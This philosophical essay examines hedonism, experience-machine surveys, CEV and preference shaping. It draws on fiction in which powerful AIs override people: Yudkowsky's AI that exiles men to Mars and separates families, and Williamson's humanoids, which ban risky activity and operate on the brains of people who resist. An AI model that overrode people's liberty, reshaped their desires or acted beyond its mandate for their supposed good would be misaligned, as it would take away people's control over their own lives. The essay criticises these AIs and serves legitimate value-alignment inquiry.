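Philosophers used to treat the machine as a quick refutation of hedonism. Spelled out, the argument needs several steps.

1. If hedonism is true, a life in the machine is better for a person than a real life with less pleasure.
2. Most reasonable people, told to ignore their responsibilities to others, prefer real life to the machine.
3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
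4. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people for its own sake is that it is good for people in itself.
5. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people, and hedonism is false.

The second and third premises follow *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018). The fourth is necessary because a majority can value something that is not good in itself, such as money. Some critics reject that premise. In *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, Baber (2008) argues that only someone who already equates welfare with satisfied preferences should accept the terms of the thought experiment. Defenders can answer that preferences might be evidence of what is good for people even if they don't make it good. Since 2010, most of the debate has been about whether people really have the preference and what explains it.

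### Who refuses, and why

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version, and about 70% of their participants refused the machine.

Many of those who refused did so for reasons Nozick had tried to exclude. In Weijers's survey, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of them rejected some feature of the scenario, for example because they worried that the machine would break down or fail to deliver the promised bliss. Others mentioned people who depended on them, and 9% gave reasons such as that coming out every two years would be depressing.

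This weakens the second premise but does not overturn it. If that third of the 66 people, about 22, had all changed their minds on learning that the machine was reliable, a smaller majority of about 44 of the 79 students would still have refused.

### People who are already inside

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking whether people already in the machine would leave it. *A Response to The Experience Machine*, a student essay (Ross, 2022), quotes his scenario. A man comes to your door and explains that someone plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake, and that your whole life so far has been a program. You can go back to your real life or stay in the machine. If you stay, he will erase your memory of the conversation.

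De Brigard gave the scenario to undergraduates who, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, had never studied philosophy. He told some nothing about their real life, others that they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, and others that they were millionaire artists in Monaco. In a follow-up, he told students only that their real life was "not at all like" the one they knew.

| What students heard about their real life | Chose reality | Stayed in the machine |
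|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| Prisoner in West Virginia | 13% | 87% |
| Millionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| Not at all like the life they knew | 41% | 59% |

De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. That would explain why they refuse to enter the machine and why many refuse to leave it. Most people should have left in every version if they cared about reality above everything, and Monaco should have tempted more of them if they cared only about pleasure.

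Only 24 students answered the prison version, and in groups of that size the gap between 50% and 54% is one person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy overstates the reversal by reporting that the share choosing reality fell to 13%, which was the result for the prison version alone. A slight majority chose reality when they were told nothing about their real lives.

The philosopher Basil Smith gave a similar scenario to a more varied group of people in two countries, and stressed that they would have to start a new life in reality. This time 71% chose to stay in the machine. Smith does not think this is a bias, because leaving means losing everyone you know, and it is reasonable to hold on to people and places you love. *Experience machine experiments*, a later paper by Weijers, takes up his explanation that the choice may be rational.

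In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) tested how much relationships matter. He asked 140 Americans whether accepting a permanent place in a machine would be the best thing for them to do for themselves, and 42% said yes. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own. Participants could never contact these loved ones again, but inside a machine they would seem to meet improved versions of them. Of this group, 68% said yes.

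Many people value reality largely because other people are in it. This is a problem for Nozick if he means that people value contact with reality in general, but it doesn't help the hedonist much. Someone who stays out of the machine to be with her actual husband, even though it offers a more charming copy of him, still cares about something besides how her life feels.

### Choosing for Boris

Reversing the scenario does not remove status quo bias, because it makes the machine the status quo. In a 2013 paper, Weijers tried to balance the two sides with a scenario in which a stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked students to ignore the effects on anyone else,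 to assume that the machine works perfectly, and to say what would be best for Boris. About 55% of 77 students chose the machine, compared with 16% who would have plugged into Nozick's machine.

Weijers also tested intermediate versions. He estimated that removing irrelevant details accounted for 16 percentage points of the difference, asking people to choose for a stranger accounted for 12, and balancing the status quo accounted for 12. On these figures, status quo bias is real but explains less than a third of the shift. Choosing for a stranger may make people more objective, as Weijers intends, but it may also make them care less about whether what the stranger experiences is real.

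Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris is much happier in the machine. Someone could think that reality is good in itself and still advise him to plug in, because so much extra pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. Rowland calls this view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism". It also fits De Brigard's figures, since people were much more willing to give up reality when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

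Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose reality. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey had no option for saying that the choice made no difference, which is the answer a hedonist should give. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The freebie problem, as Weijers and Nicholls call it, is more serious. If two lives are equally pleasant and one is also real, anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose the real one, because they lose no pleasure by doing so. Choosing it shows that people think reality might matter, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

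The Boris cases together suggest that few people treat reality as worthless, but that many would trade it for enough happiness, at least on someone else's behalf. Hedonism could still be true, but most people's judgments do not support it.

### Pills and pure pleasure

Hindriks and Douven also offered people less drastic options, according to the BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024). Of the participants, 53% were willing to take an experience pill, which makes life feel better without replacing it, and 89% were willing to take a "functioning pill", meant to improve how well a person functions overall. Hindriks thinks this fits Nozick's view, because people were more willing to accept options that kept them in closer contact with reality.

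That is plausible, but the options also differ in other ways. People are used to taking pills but not to living in tanks. The experience pill also leaves a person's beliefs about the world intact, so it tests whether feelings should suit their circumstances rather than whether it matters that those circumstances are real. It is closer to the case of Synofzik's patient, who asked to be a little happier, than to Nozick's tank.

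The philosopher K. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure with no simulated world. The question directly tests attitudes to universal wireheading, and only 5.3% called this a good future that people should want to achieve. But some participants may have imagined that the pleasure would become boring or degrading, and a question about everyone's future invites moral judgements as well as judgements about what is good for each person.

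### Where an attachment to reality might come from

Even if most people value reality for its own sake, a hedonist can try to explain the attachment away. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argues that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. People learn to care about real friends and real achievements because these have usually brought pleasure, and they go on caring about them even in an imaginary case where they bring less. On this view, someone who refuses the machine is acting on a habit formed through past pleasure.

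The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people who refuse the machine seem to be counterexamples to the claim that pleasure drives every choice, unless one posits unconscious desires for which there is no evidence. It accepts the weaker claim that the immediate distress of plugging in puts some people off, even though Nozick told them to disregard it. A desire that began as a means to pleasure may also have become a desire for something else, as when a child who first practises the piano for sweets grows up to love music.

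A related reply appeals to evolution. Animals that were content with imaginary food starved, so natural selection would have favoured an attachment to reality whether or not reality is good in itself. But evolution also explains why people value pleasure, since creatures that enjoyed eating and sex left more descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits the attachment to reality, it also threatens the value people place on pleasure.

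Hedonists can answer that people know pleasure is good by feeling it, while the belief that reality is good in itself is only an intuition about something outside experience. But feeling pleasure could at most show that pleasure is good. The claim that nothing else is good needs a separate argument, and the evolutionary explanation does not provide one.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks that bias explains the refusals, and adds risk aversion to status quo bias. De Brigard also points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Risk could well deter someone from an irreversible move into an unfamiliar machine. It is a less convincing explanation for the Americans in Weijers's study, 58% of whom refused even when asked to imagine that they had already tried the machine and found it vastly more enjoyable.

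### Extrapolating from unsteady answers

An AI that extrapolated human values would have to begin with judgements like these. The share of people who favour the machine ranges from 16% to 68%, depending on whether they choose for themselves or a stranger, and on who else has plugged in. Some of this variation comes from asking different groups of people, and some from real differences between the cases, since it is reasonable to answer differently when your family has plugged in. But the answers also seem to depend on the starting point, which alone should not alter which life is better. As Knobe (2025) discusses in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, psychologists have lost confidence in many supposed influences on judgement, but not in the effect of how a question is framed.

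In *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine*, Smith argues that the surveys are almost worthless for another reason: students filling in a form lack the emotions that a real offer would provoke. Weijers thinks this detachment makes them more rational. Anyone extrapolating human values would have to settle this dispute before deciding whether to use the calm student's answer or that of someone facing a real offer.

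Dolan (2025), in *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference*, reports research suggesting that the wish to maximise happiness is largely confined to rich, Western societies. This is a reason not to assume that Western students' answers about the experience machine represent humanity's, although the study did not concern the machine itself.

Yudkowsky's procedure would correct some of these answers. People who knew more would no longer fear that the machine might break down, and people who thought longer would notice inconsistencies. But a woman who discovers that she would refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it could resolve the conflict in several ways. She could decide that she had only been afraid of change, and stop caring whether her life is real. She could decide that reality matters enough to leave. Or she could conclude that she cares about particular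 people and would go wherever they are. The surveys show that her present answers conflict, but we can't infer from them how she would resolve the conflict.

A philosophical education does not appear to settle the question either. Guido Löhr found that philosophers answered different versions of the case only slightly more consistently than other people, and were about as likely to ignore its stipulations. They may also have absorbed the textbook view that one should refuse to enter the machine. Still, a few years of study involve far less reflection than Yudkowsky has in mind.

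Until the question is settled, an AI could offer the machine for limited periods. Nozick did not object to temporary use and thought it might even teach people something. People inside do not know they are in a machine, so the AI would have to bring them out on a schedule, as in the 1974 version, and ask whether they want to go back. De Brigard's results suggest that some might go back only because, after two years, the machine was the life they were used to.

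## A world arranged to satisfy every drive

A sufficiently powerful AI could change the world to fit people's preferences and leave their minds alone. It could give a lonely woman real friends, whereas the experience machine would give her imaginary ones. Most objections to electrodes and tanks would no longer apply, because people would really do things, with real companions, and would know what had happened to them. In two works of fiction, machines attempt this with kind intentions and horrify the people they help.

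### Stephen Grass on Mars

Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) is about an AI whose maker gave it one goal, human happiness, and 107 precautions. It was meant never to want to lie, arrange people's lives for them or tamper with their minds. It spent about three hours making itself extremely powerful, then began pursuing its goal.

Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes in a stone cell on Mars. The AI tells him it has reversed his ageing and altered his body so he will thrive on cake. Guards in the air prevent lethal violence, and his body will heal lesser injuries. The AI has also concluded that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy, because each sex is too different from what the other desires, and it is not allowed to edit anyone's mind to close the gap. So it has moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and has created ideal partners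 for both. Stephen's new partner, who is conscious and five minutes old, is in the cell with him and swears she would never have done this to anyone.

The new world meets Stephen's drives for food, safety, sex and company, and even leaves him useful work. The AI's maker had taught it that unearned wealth brings people down and hard work raises them up, so it has provided no industry. Stephen and his neighbours will have to rebuild science and technology themselves.

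But Stephen has lost his wife, Helen, and his daughter. The AI treats love as a drive that a better partner satisfies better, but he wants Helen, not someone better. He has also lost the chance to keep his promises to her, and any say in the matter. A reader quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] Failed Utopia #4-2*, a later discussion of the story, complains that Stephen never thinks of the female colleagues or friends he would also have lost, as if women mattered only as lovers.

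The story is not a direct counterexample to CEV. The AI says it knows exactly how people would have wanted its maker to program it, had they known the consequences, but that it was not programmed to care. One precaution gives people a veto by requiring the AI to shut down once 90% of them have asked for its death. The count is at 89.8% when Stephen adds his request, and the AI soon vanishes, but everything it has built stays in place. The Last Judge that Yudkowsky considered for CEV would instead look at the outcome before the AI brought it about.

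### How much Stephen's horror proves

Several early readers thought Stephen's new world was better than ours. Nobody in it grows old, and the AI expects people to be considerably happier within about a week. If the forecast is right, a hedonist should agree with these readers. *My favorite depiction of utopia*, an essay for people who hope AI will bring about a utopia, lists the story among utopian or "utopia-adjacent" worlds.

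Stephen's reaction is weak evidence against them. Another reader points out in the later discussion that the plot lasts perhaps ten minutes, all of it shock and grief. Yudkowsky himself argues in *Eutopia is Scary* that a good future would also shock people who arrived without time to adapt. In the 2004 paper, he imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

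One way to tell the two reactions apart is to ask whether they would persist if people were better informed. The abolitionists' disgust depended on false beliefs about race, whereas Stephen can accept everything the AI predicts about his future happiness and still want Helen. The AI admits that he is not really mistaken.

His wish might still fade. One reader predicted that by the time the men and women had rebuilt spaceships, they would be too content to want to reunite. Under Arbital's rule about pills, extrapolation should start from Stephen's mind before the AI's intervention. But spending decades with a new partner is different from taking a pill, and people whose marriages end often come to be glad of it. Anyone extrapolating what Stephen would want if he could "grow up farther" has to specify whether he does so with Helen or without her, and that choice could change the answer.

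### Safety without liberty

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" first appeared in Astounding Science Fiction (1947). Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. His new competitors are the humanoids, small black robots that a single brain controls from a distant planet. Their purpose is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

The humanoids offer every home a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for service. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his humanoid has told him he no longer has to work. When Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid politely explains that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. A Kirkus review of a later edition of *The Humanoids* sums up the result as a ban on anything dangerous, exciting or new.

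The humanoids meet people's needs for safety, comfort and rest, but people lose their liberty, their livelihoods and most of their sense of purpose. Early in the story, Underhill whistles as he mends a sagging screen door with a hammer and nails. He had once hoped to build power stations. The humanoids' directive doesn't cover the wish to make things, and by the end he can only sit with folded hands.

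A hedonist can condemn this world too, because Underhill is miserable in it. But Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* explains that the humanoids operate on the brains of people who find their protection frustrating, removing the impulse to rebel and even the memory of having rebelled. In a passage reproduced in Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands*, Underhill insists that he is perfectly happy so that they will not operate on him. The surgery is preference shaping, which the humanoids use when rearranging the world has failed to make someone content.

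Under the same article, Richard Centner, a retired army major, recalls telling Williamson that the story showed the danger of a well-meaning tyranny. Williamson disagreed and said it was about misused technology. The remedy depends on who is right. Better instructions might fix the humanoids if their instructions are the only problem. But if the problem is that nobody can overrule them, humanoids that let people drive and climb mountains would just be more lenient rulers.

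### The missing components

Yudkowsky cites Williamson's story in the 2004 paper as an example of what incomplete instructions could do. He asks the reader to imagine a utility function that scores a possible future *x* by adding up many components:

U(x) = U1(x) + U2(x) + … + U245(x)

Each component stands for something people care about. The number 245 is only illustrative, and he grants that human psychology does not really run on a utility function, but he argues that it contains hundreds of drives. Programmers who write down ten great moral principles give the AI, at best, V1 to V10, which are rough copies of the first ten components. The AI will go wrong wherever a copy differs from the original, and it will give no weight to components 11 to 245.

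An AI that gives liberty no weight, positive or negative, will sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain in something it does value. Suppose the AI values safety, people start with 90 points of safety and 80 of liberty, and each new prohibition adds 1 point of safety and removes 10 of liberty. The AI would impose eight prohibitions, raising safety to 98 and reducing liberty to zero.

| Prohibitions | Safety | Liberty | Total |
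|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| 2 | 92 | 60 | 152 |
| 8 | 98 | 0 | 98 |

An AI that counts only safety scores every step as an improvement, even though the total falls from 170 to 98. A person who cared about both would not have issued the first prohibition.

The damage depends on how much of other values the AI must sacrifice to gain more of the ones it was given. If liberty did not reduce safety, the AI would have no reason to restrict it. A value that the programmers left out can also survive if it helps to produce one they included, as hard work does on Mars because it makes people happy. The argument is most convincing for a very powerful AI, which can keep making small gains in safety after the easy ones have run out, even when each requires a large sacrifice of something else.

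Treating human values as a sum may also understate the harm of omitting one, because it suggests that losing one component of 245 would leave the other 244 intact. In his 2009 essay "Value Is Fragile", Yudkowsky imagines a mind that shares nearly all human values but lacks boredom. It might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever. Its other values would remain, but without boredom they would no longer produce anything like a good human life.

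Hedonists can accept that people have hundreds of drives but deny that each is a separate value. For them the true U has only one component, pleasure, and liberty matters as a source of it. The component argument gives them no reason to change their minds, but it does show what an AI that counted only pleasure could take from everyone else, including the people who refused the experience machine because they wanted real friends. CEV is meant to avoid incomplete lists by having the AI find the components in people's minds instead of having programmers write them down.

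### Challenge, stakes and stronger minds

Yudkowsky tried to describe some of the missing components in Fun Theory, a series of essays from 2008 and 2009. "High Challenge", one of the first essays listed in the index *Original Sequences*, starts with the old prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. But games take effort too, so somebody writes software to help players past the difficult parts, and somebody else makes the games themselves easier. The logical end is a game with a single button that makes the player win. Yudkowsky concludes that people want to do difficult things as well as to have done them.

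In another essay, "Emotional Involvement", Yudkowsky argues that a good life needs events with lasting consequences, especially for other people, though the stakes need not include the risk of death. A player who saves an imaginary world feels less triumph than someone who has helped one real person.

"Amputation of Destiny" discusses the Culture, the rich interstellar society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its humans live in comfort and freedom alongside vastly more intelligent AIs called Minds, which make most of the important decisions. Yudkowsky objects that the humans have become minor characters in their own history. He would prefer that the first powerful AI not be a person at all, and that people have time to grow before they share the world with minds so much more intelligent than their own.

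The humanoids fail all of these tests, but Stephen's Mars does surprisingly well. Rebuilding a civilisation is hard, the results will last, and the AI that could have overshadowed everyone is gone. The tests don't cover what Stephen has lost, so they can't be a complete list of what a good future needs.

Arguments that rely on fiction also need care, because a life with few serious troubles may be dull to read about and still be good to live. *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story*, an essay by a professional storyteller, discusses Yudkowsky's remark that nobody would want to live in any utopia yet invented, along with the standard advice that stories must contain conflict.

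### Rules instead of arrangements

CEV answers both stories with the small set of learnable background rules in Yudkowsky's "Nice Place to Live". These rules are regularities in how the world behaves, like laws of nature. Under one current rule, people age, weaken, slowly lose neurons and die, and Yudkowsky would like to replace it. The rules should also be clear enough for people to predict and change their surroundings.

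People can only plan in a world they can predict. If an AI adjusts each outcome to suit the person concerned, that person's choices have little effect on what happens.

Some of the AI's changes on Mars fit the description well. People no longer age, and violence no longer kills. Stephen could learn both rules in a minute, and neither tells him what to do with his time. Choosing him a new partner is the kind of detailed management that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. But a rule can be easy to learn and still be terrible, such as "men live on Mars and women live elsewhere" or "nobody may do anything dangerous". CEV depends on people's extrapolated wishes to tell good rules from bad ones, so this reply is only as reliable as the extrapolation.

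Yudkowsky also guesses that people would want the AI to satisfice, or settle for a good enough outcome instead of searching for the best one. The AI would give civilisation "emergency first aid" and a breathing space to grow up, without doing humanity's work or deciding its future. This would also make the extrapolation easier, because the AI would only have to find measures acceptable across most of the futures people might choose, not predict the best choice for any individual.

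In the invented example, an AI that was satisfied with 92 points of safety would stop after two prohibitions, at a total of 152. That is much better than a total of 98, but still worse than leaving people alone, because the AI still gives liberty no weight. A threshold also doesn't forbid the AI from going further. An AI that continues to 98 points of safety has also reached 92, so its designers would need to give it another reason to prefer small interventions.

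### Whether a helper can leave people to manage alone

Yudkowsky lists self-reliance among the things he values in humanity, but it is hard for a helper to provide. Samantha Atkins, one of his early correspondents, asked why humanity should accept a solution from outside when it could grow into solving its own problems. He answered that the programmers and their donors are human and intend the solution, so in a highly abstract sense humanity would be solving its own problems. That answer may be adequate for humanity as a whole, but it would be little comfort to a researcher who has spent twenty years on a disease and learns that an AI cured it overnight.

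Underhill's screen door is a simpler case. If he wants to mend it himself and a humanoid mends it first, he doesn't get what he wanted, however good the repair. Nozick disliked the result machine for much the same reason. If the humanoid leaves the door alone, Underhill can get his wish, even if the humanoid supplies the nails, as a hardware shop does.

Suppose instead that it secretly steadies Underhill's hammer so that he cannot fail. He feels just as proud, so a hedonist would see no loss. A desire theorist would see one, because Underhill wanted to mend the door himself and only partly did. We can measure his contribution by how much the result depends on him. If nine repairs in ten hold when he is careful and three in ten when he is careless, his care adds six successful repairs in ten. A helper that makes all ten hold either way improves the results, but his care no longer affects them.

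A helper can satisfy a wish to achieve something unaided if it sets the conditions beforehand and then does not intervene, but not if it manages the result. It also cannot satisfy a wish to owe nothing to anyone, though no one raised by parents is in that position now.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to be similarly restrained about ideas. It should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because people should invent their own philosophies. Otherwise they might one day ask their extrapolated volition a question and find that they have no other way to answer it.

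If the AI holds back and leaves a disease for human researchers to cure, their achievement is real, but patients die while they work. Emergency first aid would presumably include the cure, and then medical research, too, becomes something people do only because they enjoy it.

### Are chosen challenges enough?

Some philosophers think that would be no great loss. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" and argues that people whose every need was met would spend their time on games. Many people already live partly like this. Climbers take a hard route up a mountain when there is an easy path, and chess has flourished although computers have beaten the best human players for decades. One early reader of "Failed Utopia #4-2" thought the men's quest to cross space and find the women would give them a worthy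 purpose, even though the AI had created the obstacle.

Yudkowsky's point about stakes is the best reply. Underhill whistled as he mended the door partly because he liked using his hands, but also because the door needed mending and his family used it. If the humanoids loosened a hinge every night to give him something to do, the work would be just as difficult, but he might well stop whistling once he found out. Suits himself ends his book with the fear that many people would find life worthless if they believed they were only playing games.

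The opposing view can accommodate some of this, since chosen activities can have consequences for other people. A footballer who misses training lets down her team, and an AI that supplied all the world's food would not, by doing so, raise anyone's children or maintain anyone's friendships. A world without need would, however, lack work that someone must do to keep others from suffering. People who nurse the sick may value such work highly, but few would want others to fall ill to provide it.

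A chosen challenge may also need to be protected from an AI's help. A climber who can call an AI at any moment has to keep deciding not to, and the woman who asked others to restrict her use of her thalamic electrode shows how hard that can be. A background rule that the AI never answers calls from certain mountains could remove the temptation for climbers there, but it would also leave them without rescue if they fell.

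## A drug that creates a desire and then satisfies it

The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a much gentler way of changing what someone wants than the humanoids' brain surgery. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. The desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but you never will, because Parfit will supply all you need. The rest of your day will go on as before.

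The drug is a simple case of preference shaping, which is easy to confuse with wireheading. An electrode supplies only a reward signal, whereas Parfit's drug gives you a real desire for another injection, which you then actually get. You also know what Parfit has done to you, so you don't have the false beliefs that the experience machine gives its users. If something is wrong with the arrangement, it must be the desire itself or the way you came to have it.

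### Adding up the mornings

Parfit is arguing against desire theories that he calls *Summative*. These theories assign each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and add them up over a life. Suppose fulfilling the morning desire scores 8. You would also prefer not to be an addict, but only mildly, since the drug does you no harm and the main nuisance is remembering to carry it. Suppose this unfulfilled desire scores −2 a day. You gain 6 points a day, or 2,190 a year, so the theory implies that Parfit has made your life much better by addicting you.

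Parfit expects you to refuse, and he thinks you would be right. Hedonists can easily agree, because the injections bring no pleasure.

A desire theorist might ignore any desire that the person would rather not have. Parfit rejects this revision because it implies that great pain is not bad for the person who feels it. People in great pain want it to stop, but they would rather not have that desire, since a sensation they didn't mind would not be painful. The theorist would therefore have to ignore their desire for the pain to stop.

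Parfit prefers to count only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. Your desire for the drug each morning gets no separate weight, because you already considered it when you formed your view of the addiction. Yudkowsky's clause "were more the people we wished we were" also gives a person's view of a craving priority over the craving itself.

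### A craving or a cup of coffee

In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Heathwood defends the Summative theories and finds Parfit's definition of "global" unclear. Each morning you could consider that day's injection as a whole, which would seem to make your desire for it global too. And the wish to become a philosopher shapes most of a career but is not about a whole life.

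Heathwood also doubts that the drug is possible. You would have to want the injection badly, notice that you were getting it, go on wanting it while you got it, and still feel no pleasure. Parfit defines a pleasure as an experience that people want while they are having it, so by his definition the injection should be pleasant. It then resembles a morning coffee that a friend introduced you to and that you now look forward to every day, which gives you no reason to complain as long as the coffee doesn't run out.

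You would still prefer not to have the desire. Heathwood compares this preference to the aversion that someone with a severe religious upbringing may feel towards an innocent pleasure. It would be best to lose the aversion, but anyone who can't should enjoy the pleasure anyway.

Berridge's research suggests that something close to Parfit's drug is possible, since cocaine users worked for doses too low to feel. The objection may still fail, because Heathwood thinks "desire" has more than one sense and only one of them is connected with pleasure. A Summative theorist could count only desires in that sense. The morning urge would then be either a compulsion, which adds nothing to your life, or a real attraction that is pleasant to satisfy.

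This is a good defence against the drug as Parfit describes it, but it would be a worrying principle for a powerful AI to follow. If giving someone a pleasant and easily satisfied craving benefits them, the AI has a reason to give people as many such cravings as they can have.

In his other argument for global preferences, Parfit compares fifty superb years with an endless life barely worth living. On a Summative theory, the second is better if it lasts long enough, but Parfit prefers the first. Heathwood replies with a series of small trades. Most people would accept a life that lasted twice as long if each year were 95% as good. After 25 such trades, the life would last about 1.7 billion years at 28% of the original quality, and further trades would eventually make it barely worth living. Someone who would accept every trade but reject the result has inconsistent preferences. An AI that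 extrapolated this person's volition could not simply adopt their global preference, because more thought might reverse it.

### A desire as a debt

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige denies that we do people any good by giving them extra desires and satisfying them. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish for exactly that. Fehige doubts that we have done her a favour. In his view, what matters is avoiding unfulfilled desires, and a fulfilled desire is worth no more than no desire at all. Creating a desire and satisfying it is like borrowing money and repaying it, which makes nobody richer. The morning injections would therefore score 0, and your unfulfilled wish to be free of the drug would make you slightly worse off overall.

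This gives the answer Parfit wants, but it also implies that a life in which every wish came true would be no better than never having existed, and that a life with one unmet wish would be worse. Fehige accepts these implications, but most people who like his answer about Kate would not.

His view also does little to stop an AI from *removing* desires. If the lonely woman from the earlier example stops wanting company, her unfulfilled desire disappears and her score rises to 0, the same score she would get by finding friends. Unless her old wish still counts after she has lost it, an AI following Fehige has no reason to prefer helping her find friends.

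The political theorist Brian Barry suggested the less drastic view that it is good to satisfy the desires people already have, but there is no reason to create more. This fits ordinary ideas about helping, but it is hard to state consistently. Once someone has given Kate the pill, painting the tree seems to benefit her. So an AI could create a desire in her on Monday, without claiming any credit for it, and benefit her by satisfying it on Tuesday.

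### Sour grapes

Desires can also adjust to circumstances without a drug or designer. In 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences using the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes Elster's idea as an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster defines adaptive preferences by this process alone and makes no claim about whether the fox would be better off with the grapes.

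Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes two criticisms. Elster and his followers object that such preferences are not autonomous. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more concerned that satisfaction can hide deprivation. People who live with severe deprivation may scale down their wants to avoid constant frustration, and a survey might then find them fairly satisfied. Sen and Nussbaum want governments to look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat well or go to school. An AI that measured only satisfaction might do little to help people who had learned to expect almost nothing.

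But dismissing these preferences can insult the people who hold them. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the philosopher Serene Khader objects to Western feminists portraying women elsewhere as mere victims of backward cultures. She thinks outsiders should treat oppressed people as agents who make reasonable choices among limited options. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of public opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, describes a similar disagreement among theorists, some of whom regard women who accept abuse as irrational or lacking in autonomy, while others think acceptance can be a sound response to bad alternatives.

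Part of the disagreement disappears if we ask whether the woman's wants have changed at all. If she stays with a violent husband because she has no money and nowhere to go, she may just prefer staying to being homeless, and would leave tomorrow if she had a flat. An AI that observed only her behaviour would miss this, but it could find out by offering her a flat. It would then be widening her options without assuming she had misunderstood her own life. By contrast, the fox's wants have changed if it would still refuse the grapes after someone put them on the ground.

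Breakey notes that few critics reject adapted preferences completely. A runner who damages her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted her preferences to a limit, but it would be odd to tell her that she does not really enjoy swimming.

### The citizens of *Brave New World*

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), a world government deliberately adjusts what people want. It grows embryos in bottles and assigns each one to a caste. Nurses show low-caste babies books and flowers, then frighten them with alarms and electric shocks until they shrink from both. Recorded voices teach sleeping children to be glad of their caste.

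In *Brave New World*, the state shapes preferences by conditioning lower-caste children to hate flowers. The director of the hatchery explains that a love of nature doesn't keep factories busy, because people can look at a landscape for free. The state therefore teaches the lower castes to hate the countryside but love country sports, which require train tickets and equipment. One of the world's rulers says that people get what they want and "never want what they can't get". When conditioning fails, people take soma, a drug that produces pleasure directly and so comes closer to wireheading.

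Offering these citizens more options would reveal little discontent. Most would find parenthood disgusting and solitude unbearable, and would turn down a life with either. They endorse their lives as a whole, so even a theory that counts only global preferences has trouble explaining what is wrong with those lives.

Many hedonists would reply that little is wrong, provided the citizens are as happy as they seem. A worker who enjoys running a lift all day has a pleasant life, and thwarted ambitions seem unlikely to improve it. Nussbaum could answer that the worker has never had a real chance to learn, love or live differently, whether or not he misses it. Elster's followers could object to how the worker acquired his preferences.

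That second objection needs care, because education changes desires too. Few people want to read poetry or play the cello before someone teaches them to. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke argues that changing a preference is sometimes the kindest thing to do. Her example is Ann, a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons can fix. Her parents could encourage an interest in painting or sport, or introduce her to punk. Zinke also imagines an older Ann who wants a honeymoon in the mountains with a man who wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and want to go together, so they can both be satisfied only if one of their preferences changes.

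Zinke considers a rule that says to satisfy people's actual preferences first, and to change them only if satisfying them is impossible. The rule handles both of Ann's problems, and it would stop an AI from giving people cravings for whatever was easiest to supply. But Zinke points out that nobody who cares only about total satisfaction has a reason to adopt it. The obvious reasons, such as Ann's autonomy or her authorship of her own wishes, appeal to something other than total satisfaction. The rule also depends heavily on what counts as impossible. A powerful AI could probably repair Ann's voice, but a less scrupulous one could call a wish impossible when it was only hard to satisfy.

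Unlike Huxley's nurses, Ann's parents also leave her able to change her mind. She can try painting, hate it and go back to singing, whereas the babies cannot weigh the case against flowers or easily undo what they have learned. This is a difference of degree, since parents reward and scold small children long before the children can weigh reasons. Good intentions alone don't distinguish the two cases, because a kind ruler could use electric shocks for a child's own good.

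### Earlier preferences, later ones, or both

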